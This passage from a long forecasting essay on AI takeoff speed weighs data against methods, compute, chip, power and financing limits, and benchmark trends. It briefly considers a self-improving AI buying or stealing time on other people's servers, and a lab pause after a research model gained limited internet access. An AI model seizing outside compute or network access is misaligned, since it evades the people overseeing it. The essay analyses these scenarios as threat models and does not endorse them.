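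The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ calculations, so the estimates for 2023 extend the trend by a factor of roughly 100,000. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs, which few researchers have tried to scale up. Small experiments have misled researchers before. OpenAI's 2020 recommendation was wrong partly because it was based on small models. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence against the simple formula C = A × T conclusive, which seems too strong. But their general point is plausible, and the formula had little direct support in the first place.

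To show what could go wrong, Cunningham and colleagues offer a deliberately extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Under this formula, better methods help only when there is enough compute to use them. In this example, methods and compute double together twice, then compute stops growing.

| Step | Methods (A) | Compute (T) | Ability if C = A × T | Ability if C = min(A, T) × T |
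|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Both double | 20 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Both double again | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Only methods double | 80 | 40 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| Only methods double again | 160 | 40 | 6,400 | 1,600 |

Once compute stops at 40, ability can never exceed 40², or 1,600, however good the methods become. In the first three rows, methods and compute grow together, and the two formulas give identical results. Methods and compute have mostly grown together in the real data too, so we can't tell from past progress what would happen if only one kept growing. An AI confined to its existing chips might discover much better training methods but have too little compute to benefit from them.

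Cunningham and colleagues also give a reply to this argument, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit huge training runs because everyone was planning huge training runs, and they had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed amount of compute. If chips became scarce, or if a company told an AI to improve itself without more chips, research might turn to getting more from small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. Economists call this kind of shift "directed technical change".

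This reply is reasonable, but it can't be the whole explanation. A method that saved compute at every scale would be just as valuable to a company with a million chips, so companies have always had a reason to look for one. Ho similarly asks why nobody has found such methods already if they are easy to find, but still thinks they might exist and that very capable AI researchers might find them. Companies may also have found some and kept them secret.

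Compute also affects methods because researchers need it to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues model the extreme case, in which experimental compute is the only input to research. In this model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon.

### Better methods or better data?

The leftover in these calculations also includes improvements in training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for most of the leftover. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, which has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Qwen3 was trained on more data, including large amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that closely resembled the tasks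 later used to test it.

Companies also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write problems and worked answers, and they build copies of websites for models to practise on. Millidge estimated that two of the main suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI developers. This spending is strong evidence that companies value better data, but it doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from it. Millidge admitted having no detailed evidence and proposed training old and new designs on old and new data, with compute held fixed, to find out.

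In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han compared the effects of better data and better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe and one public dataset, then trained small models on different combinations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At the largest budget, 10¹⁹ calculations, switching from 2019 to 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while the change in recipes cut it by a factor of only 3.7.

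The newest recipe and dataset together gave about a 15-fold improvement over six years, or 1.57 times a year. The total is far below the 44-fold gain from multiplying 12 by 3.7, and the annual rate is well below the usual estimate of three times a year. Patel and Han suggest that their models may have been too small to show some of the gains.

The result supports Millidge, but the balance could differ in the largest models. A small model has little room to store what it learns, so careful filtering helps it a lot. A large one can also learn from mediocre text, and it needs so much text that strict filtering may leave too little. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10 to 1,000 times Patel and Han's largest budget, in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. That comparison used different datasets from Patel and Han's, so it is only a hint that data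 matters less at scale.

Compute savings are also a poor measure of what many new designs achieved. As training runs grew, they became unstable, ran out of memory or became very slow, and much research went into fixing these problems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives the example of long documents. The original transformer could handle them in principle, but beyond a fairly short length it needed so much memory that the chips were almost idle. A 2019 change made longer documents practical but lost some quality, and later designs recovered most of the loss. These changes wouldn't produce a large gain in a small model reading short texts, but without such changes companies couldn't have used much of the compute they bought.

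If data has driven much of the progress, AI's ability to speed up further progress depends on what kind of data models need next. Most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment were selected from the same huge archive of web pages, and the gains from filtering it again are limited. But the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to them that automated researchers could do such filtering well, because they can try a filter, train a small model and check the score.

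Millidge is less optimistic about the expert-written material, arguing that the need for so much of it suggests today's models lack some essential ability to learn, and that covering every human skill this way would be slow and very expensive. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow an AI-driven acceleration but probably wouldn't stop it. Patel and Han didn't test artificially generated data or practice environments, which AI systems might be able to produce for themselves.

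## How do chips, electricity and money limit the pace of AI development?

A company can copy a better method or dataset almost instantly, but adding computing power takes longer because someone has to raise money, make chips, construct a building, supply it with electricity and install the machines. These delays limit how fast a developer's compute can grow, even if its models suddenly become much more capable.

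### From money to a trained model

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power, so cloud companies make much of the initial investment. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. In February they had forecast about $650 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). Some of this spending has little to do with AI, since about a third of Amazon's went to businesses outside its cloud division. Even so, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share.

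Google spends about 65% of its infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centers. The AI chips in those servers combine processors, made on silicon wafers, with stacks of very fast memory. A separate packaging step joins the two, and a shortage at any stage delays the finished chip. Making an advanced chip takes months, and building a new chip factory takes years.

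The world's AI computing capacity has still grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported by Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. Epoch AI made the estimate by converting quarterly chip sales into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) gives a 90% range of six to eight months for the doubling time.

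The seven-month doubling time partly reflects unusually fast growth in 2023. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter grew at about sixfold a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. If that continues, growth in total capacity will gradually slow to the same rate.

The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. When Epoch AI tracks a site by satellite, it normally assumes that operation begins 150 days after the roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network.

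The largest AI sites have grown quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists xAI's Colossus as the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, with 200,000 chips, a cost of $7 billion and a power requirement of 300 megawatts. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, later held the record, until Colossus 2 overtook it. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle site has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. Epoch AI also found that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while its power capacity has doubled every ten months. Those rates equal 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold growth a year, so the largest site's computing capacity per watt rises by roughly 40% a year.

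Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt is enough electricity for around a million US homes. The world's AI chips now draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state. A developer therefore needs a site with a large grid connection or its own generators, and such sites are scarce. Anthropic's data center partner Fluidstack is working with several developers at five sites, partly so that they can build at the same time.

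Experts disagree about whether electricity is the tightest limit. Epoch AI called it a key constraint in late 2025. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of the chip analyst Dylan Patel's views, argues that the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year with gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades, and that memory and processors will be the main bottlenecks by 2030. Even Patel's optimistic account involves long waits, since some of the money companies spent in 2025 went on turbines and power contracts for sites due to open between 2027 and 2029.

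The cost of the most expensive training runs has also risen quickly. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that it had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and, at that rate, would pass $1 billion by 2027. A developer's total compute bill is much larger because it also includes experiments and serving customers. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

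| Stage | Typical delay | Recent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Financing | Months to arrange, then a year or more to pay out | 1.8× (capital spending by four large companies) |
| Chip production | Months per chip, years for a new factory | 2.5× (new capacity added each quarter) |
| Data center construction | Up to about two years | 3.3× (computing capacity of the largest site) |
| Power supply | Two to four years for some turbines and contracts | 2.3× (power capacity of the largest site) |
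| Training run | Months | 5× (compute), 2.4× (cost) |

Companies normally work around these delays by ordering years ahead, but they couldn't do that in a hard takeoff. If a developer's AI improved dramatically in January, the company might borrow the money for a large data center by spring, but the data center might not open for another two years.

A self-improving AI could also try to use other people's chips, as Yudkowsky expected, by buying or stealing time on servers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Taking over every other AI chip in the world would have been impossible, and would only have multiplied OpenAI's compute by seven to ten. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, so that increase equals about a year and a half of growth at that rate.

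### How better models pay for more chips

Revenue from one model helps pay for the compute for the next, but developers don't have to wait for that revenue because lenders will advance money based on expected sales.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic has financed its computing power. In November 2025 the company announced a $50 billion investment in computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) was less than $9 billion. Lenders have since committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans, and if it stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money by selling the chips.

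Broadcom, a chip supplier that benefits from the deal, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of this debt. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the remaining $4.5 billion, which has no guarantee, pays 8.5%, partly because its lenders are also repaid last. Another $15.2 billion of debt funds five data centers, and Google has promised to cover some of the rent if Fluidstack can't.

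Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The Information has presented the opposite view, that capital is the main bottleneck, citing an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Epoch AI has the better evidence for the near term, since lenders did supply the money, much of it before Anthropic's revenue took off. But Anthropic's revenue then grew fivefold in about five months, and its annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. Lenders might lend much less to a company whose sales had stalled.

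OpenAI may soon provide a test. Its annualized revenue rose from over $25 billion in February 2026 to about $50 billion at the end of November, but barely changed in the last two months of that period, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), it took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which means it spent roughly two dollars for every dollar it earned.

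These revenue figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full. A widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI in September was calculated the same way, as Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026).

The cloud companies are also spending ahead of their income. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had a combined free cash flow (the money left after paying for operations and investments) of $62 billion over the past twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. So AI's revenue is very large but doesn't yet pay for the growth in compute. Investors are covering the difference because they expect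 much more revenue later.

Turning revenue into new hardware is also slow compared with a hard takeoff. The lenders to Anthropic's chip project release money in about 16 stages as the machines arrive, and they expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027, more than a year and a half after Anthropic announced its plan. A very successful model might bring in billions of dollars within weeks, but most of the new hardware this pays for would arrive a year or two later.

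### Shortages, protests, export controls and pauses

In spring 2026 Anthropic had more customers than it could serve, and paying users ran into usage limits and outages (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026). The price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of the year. Anthropic then agreed to rent all of xAI's original Colossus data center, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. It will pay xAI up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. A company can evidently end its own shortage in much less than two years if it pays enough, but this deal only moved existing chips from one developer to another.

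Companies with money to spend can't always get capacity on time. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. Its chief financial officer said demand still exceeded supply.

Residents have also stopped individual projects. Google withdrew a plan for a data center in Indianapolis in September 2025, just before the city council was due to vote. The following month, Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, but said it would look for another in the area. Cancellations like these delay a company and may lose it a good grid connection, but data center construction nationwide has continued to accelerate. Local opposition would have to block many more sites to slow AI development as a whole.

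US export controls have probably had a larger effect, because they restrict a whole country's access to the best chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Chinese developers have partly avoided the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 makes this harder. It requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

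Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, reportedly expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) attributes this to unnamed sources. It is a worst-case forecast, and nobody has yet observed the effect. If it's roughly right, losing a large part of its chips would slow a capable developer by about half but not stop it.

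Developers have also chosen to slow down. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It also stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay on November 30. The company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

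A six-week delay to Anthropic's big run could have very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives, though it may affect Anthropic's position in the race. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a response to Amodei from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One reason to expect a small effect is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so the big run can use any methods it produces. Other companies also continue their work during the delay.

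A rule that applies to every new model would have more effect. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own capabilities research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such waits in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is still modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These results depend heavily on the forecasting model, and nobody has measured how much any of the 2026 pauses slowed development. They suggest that holding up one large training run does little to slow AI if experiments continue.

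### Can compute keep growing this fast?

Chips, electricity and money have set the pace of AI development, but they haven't made it slow. OpenAI's data center capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, which is very fast for an industry that depends on factories and power stations. Anyone who argues that physical bottlenecks guarantee a decades-long takeoff needs to explain why growth has been this fast despite them.

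Part of this growth can't last, however, because it comes from the leading developers taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. In a simple example from Epoch AI, the top two companies start with 20% of that compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total only triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% in five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the world's total.

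To keep quadrupling compute beyond that point, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even after allowing for cheaper chips. Total AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. It could double several more times only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster. Unless that happens, Epoch AI expects the growth of frontier compute to slow within a few years, though it doesn't expect progress to stop. Even on a flat budget, developers could keep adding chips every year, and the chips would keep improving.

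Financial forecasts point to a sharper slowdown. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by the largest cloud companies rising from $97 billion in 2020 to $777 billion in 2026, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion from 2027 to 2030. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so with a flat budget, new capacity would grow by about 30% a year, compared with 150% recently. These forecasts could easily be too low, since the companies raised their plans for 2026 by around $80 billion between February and October and expect to spend significantly more in 2027.

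Whitfill and colleagues estimated how far a slowdown in compute would hold back the time horizon. In their model, compute lengthens it both directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, through experiments that lead to better methods:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of research compute

Here γ, which they estimate at about 0.45, is the percentage increase in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. The other constant, r, is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more experimental compute.

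At OpenAI, compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025. If both quadruple every year, the time horizon takes about 2.2 years to grow twentyfold, roughly from one working day to one working month. If compute only doubles each year and the time horizon slows with it, the same increase takes about 4.3 years.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for more demanding milestones because more of the wait for them falls in the period of slow growth.

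The result changes little if human researchers also contribute to better methods. Halving compute growth would then cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, by the paper's rough calculation. The delay grows much more if each further increase in compute helps less than the one before, which the paper's data weakly support. In that case, the ability to do week-long tasks arrives seven years late instead of two.

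Whitfill and colleagues assume that only compute limits the search for better methods, so in their model millions of automated researchers would make no difference without more chips for experiments. Their forecast therefore can't show whether a hard takeoff is possible. It is best read as an estimate of what would happen if AI development kept working roughly as it did from 2018 to 2025 and the money started to run short.

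## Has AI capability risen smoothly or in jumps, and has any developer pulled away?

Test results don't yet clearly show a leap far above trend or a lead that rivals can't close, either of which would be a sign of a single project taking off. The closest thing to a leap in general ability came with a new kind of model in late 2024, and rivals have since matched each leading model within about seven months. But the tests have weaknesses, some of which matter a lot for this question.

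### How researchers measure general ability

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years. At first every model scores near zero, later every model scores near 100%, and the timing of the rise depends mostly on how hard the questions are. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) avoids this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. It uses the statistics behind standardized exams, giving each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a:

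expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. GPT-4 and a 2026 model may have no useful test in common, but models released between them share tests with both.

Epoch AI scales its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, which makes one point a twentieth of the gap between them. A point doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of useful work, so AI's usefulness may not grow in a straight line even if ECI scores do.

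The index also becomes less reliable as fewer tests remain hard for the models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult math problems, and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. Under the index's formula, a rise from 98% to 99% counts as much as one from 50% to 67%, so a few faulty questions can noticeably change a model's estimated ability.

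A high score may also be weak evidence that a model can do ordinary work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The two best averaged 65%, and none reliably met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff. Their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, top the ECI but didn't meet that standard either, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

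METR's time horizon has a more natural unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies. The researchers recorded over 800 attempts by skilled people, totaling 2,529 hours, and estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. They then had each model attempt each task about eight times and fitted this curve:

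probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in 2025. Models' horizons for an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter, which for o3 would be roughly 20 to 30 minutes. With a curve of this shape, o3 should complete about a fifth of eight-hour tasks.

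The growth of the horizon is more reliable than its level at any moment. If METR chose easy tasks, every model's horizon would come out too long, but the trend would change little. The human times also depend on who does the work. When METR timed real fixes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Models did worse on "messy" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, but improved on them at a similar rate.

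A harder problem is that METR's longest tasks take 30 hours. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a horizon of 14 hours. If horizons double every four months, they would have passed 30 hours around June. Todd estimated about 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April without releasing it to the public, but had to infer this from the model's scores on other tests.

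Opus 4.6's time horizon at 80% success was one hour, a fourteenth of its horizon at 50% success. The gap was previously around fivefold, so the headline 50% figure now makes models look more dependable on long tasks than they are.

### Has progress sped up?

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. A doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 each year. They noted that progress might have been faster since 2024. METR's later update, Time Horizon 1.1 (2026), added longer tasks and found a doubling time of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, which multiplies the horizon by about eight each year. Going from day-long tasks to month-long ones would take about two and a half years at the old rate and a year and a half at the new one.

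The ECI shows a similar change. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 6 points a year before September 2024 and has risen by 14 a year since. That month, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Developers train such models to work through a problem at length before they answer.

But almost any series of points can look as if it bends upward. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for acceleration more carefully, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, and another used separate lines for reasoning models and the rest. Others bent upward continuously, including a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

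To compare the curves, the researchers fitted each one to the data up to some date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. A curve that fits old data only because it is flexible will usually predict new data badly. The overall conclusions were the same across four ways of preparing the data, which included counting only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases.

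Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The two separate lines predicted best, with a one-time jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend roughly two to three times as steep. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models taking it get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could be hard to detect.

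The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other skills may not have improved as quickly.

The study's two straight lines describe a single change to a faster but steady pace. If AI were increasingly speeding up its own development, progress should instead follow a curve that keeps getting steeper. Several such curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines. The data up to April 2026 therefore show that progress got faster, but not whether it was still accelerating.

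Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, set a record of 174, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. The post-2024 trend line predicted 168 for that date, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. The record was thus about five months ahead of trend, at the edge of what Epoch AI would expect from normal variation. GPT-6.2 Astra's similar score makes it less likely that the record was a fluke.

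But part of the excess may come from changes in the index. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By October 23, those scores had risen to 169 and 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI fitted its trend to scores from before these revisions. If Fable 5.2's score includes a similar shift, the model is only three or four points ahead.

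The record also followed a slow summer. No model released between mid-June and mid-August beat the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had scored on June 9, which left the best score two points below trend. The best score rose 11.5 points in the five months from that model to Fable 5.2, twice the usual pace, or about 45% faster than usual after subtracting three points for revisions. That is a reason to suspect a further acceleration, but another slow summer would make it look like noise.

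### Four candidate jumps

DeepMind's AlphaGo was a real jump in a narrow field. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported that AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The strongest earlier programs had come from much smaller efforts. DeepMind used a large research team and, for its strongest version, 176 graphics chips, so the jump came partly from a rich company entering a neglected field. Frontier AI is now far from neglected, so a jump of this kind seems less likely there.

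OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) compared it with seven smaller models trained in the same way. GPT-3's error in predicting text was close to what the smaller models' results implied, but its arithmetic was much more surprising. The next-largest model got two-digit addition right about half the time and three-digit addition almost never. GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions right and 80% of the three-digit ones.

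Wei, Tay and colleagues collected many similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If important abilities often appear this way, a company might train a slightly larger model and find it far more capable than expected.

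Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these apparent jumps result from how the tests are scored. Suppose a model gets credit for a five-digit answer only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, its score rises from 3% to 33% and then to 77%. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its improvement with size looked gradual. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

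This explains many of the jumps, but probably not all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

All-or-nothing scores also matter in practice, because people usually want a whole job done. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months of 2026, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of runs at that setting and 17% at the hardest. Results from the basic setting alone would suggest a sudden leap, while results from the hardest would suggest that models had only just started to improve. Companies can't hand over many AI research jobs until a model does them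 reliably, so AI's role in that research could change abruptly even while the ECI rises smoothly.

Reasoning models are the best candidate for a jump in general ability. The best ECI score just before they appeared was 130, and o1-mini scored 136.6. The new trend line began 4.6 points above the old one, equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier pace. The steeper slope has mattered more, because the trend has risen 14 points a year instead of 6 for over two years, adding 8 points to the gap each year.

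Claude Mythos Preview caused a similar argument in April 2026. Todd notes that on Anthropic's version of the ECI, the model represented about six months of progress in two months. But outsiders who converted that result to Epoch AI's scale got about 161, only slightly above the trend line's 159.6. The converted score relies on the same Anthropic data, so it isn't an independent check. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large training run, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use.

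Todd suggested watching whether the next big releases were also above trend. GPT-5.5 Pro was about a point and a half above it in April, and Claude Fable 5 was half a point above it in June, before the slow summer. So Mythos doesn't seem to have started a faster trend, at least on the ECI. Mythos was known mainly for hacking, and its lead there was also brief. It scored 165 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, and GPT-5.5 scored 162 later the same month, though some of these scores come from only a few tests.

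Past technologies give a rough idea of how unusual a much bigger leap would be. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), the research group AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. It found ten events that clearly produced jumps of more than a century. The first atomic bombs, for example, produced a jump of roughly 7,000 years in explosive power per kilogram. The other events included the first transatlantic telegraph and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

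Very large jumps do happen, but these trends probably overstate how often. AI Impacts picked many of them because someone already suspected a jump, and most cover many decades. Whether a technology counts as a jump also depends on the measure. Atomic bombs, for example, brought no clear leap in explosive power per dollar. AlexNet was influential, but by AI Impacts' measure it equalled less than ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

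The nine months of progress gained from reasoning models is tiny by these standards. But a jump of a century's progress is too high a bar for a field that moves as fast as AI. At the old rate of 6 points a year, it would be 600 ECI points, while GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2 are only 48 points apart. Even a jump of five years' progress would shock people working on AI, and nothing on the ECI has come close to that since 2023.

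### How long do leads last?

Yudkowsky expected one project to leave the others far behind. Epoch AI's scores and release dates make it possible to test this by measuring how long it took another company to match or beat a record-setting model.

| Record-setting model | Released | First rival to match it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 11.5 months |
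| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 3.5 months |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 7 months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 3.5 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 4 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 3 months |
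| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1.5 months |

Scores are uncertain by two or three points, so the delays are only approximate. xAI's Grok 4, for example, came within 0.2 points of o3 after three months. But leads have clearly not been growing. OpenAI's lead with GPT-4 was the longest, and the record-holding company changed nine times between March 2023 and June 2026.

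The most recent lead was even shorter. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first at 169, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon three points behind. Fable 5.2 then moved five points ahead, which is about four months of progress at the usual rate. By November 17, Epoch AI had measured GPT-6.2 Astra at roughly the same level as Fable 5.2.

Which company is ahead also depends on the test. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall but trailed it by three points in software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark covering fields such as chip design, law and biology, but found it weak at software engineering. These results are closer to Hanson's picture of rivals with different strengths than to one system that is best at everything.

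Still, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set ECI records since GPT-4. In August 2026 the newest models from xAI and Meta were six or seven points behind the best score, or about half a year of progress at the current rate. That fits Lambert's expectation of a small oligopoly.

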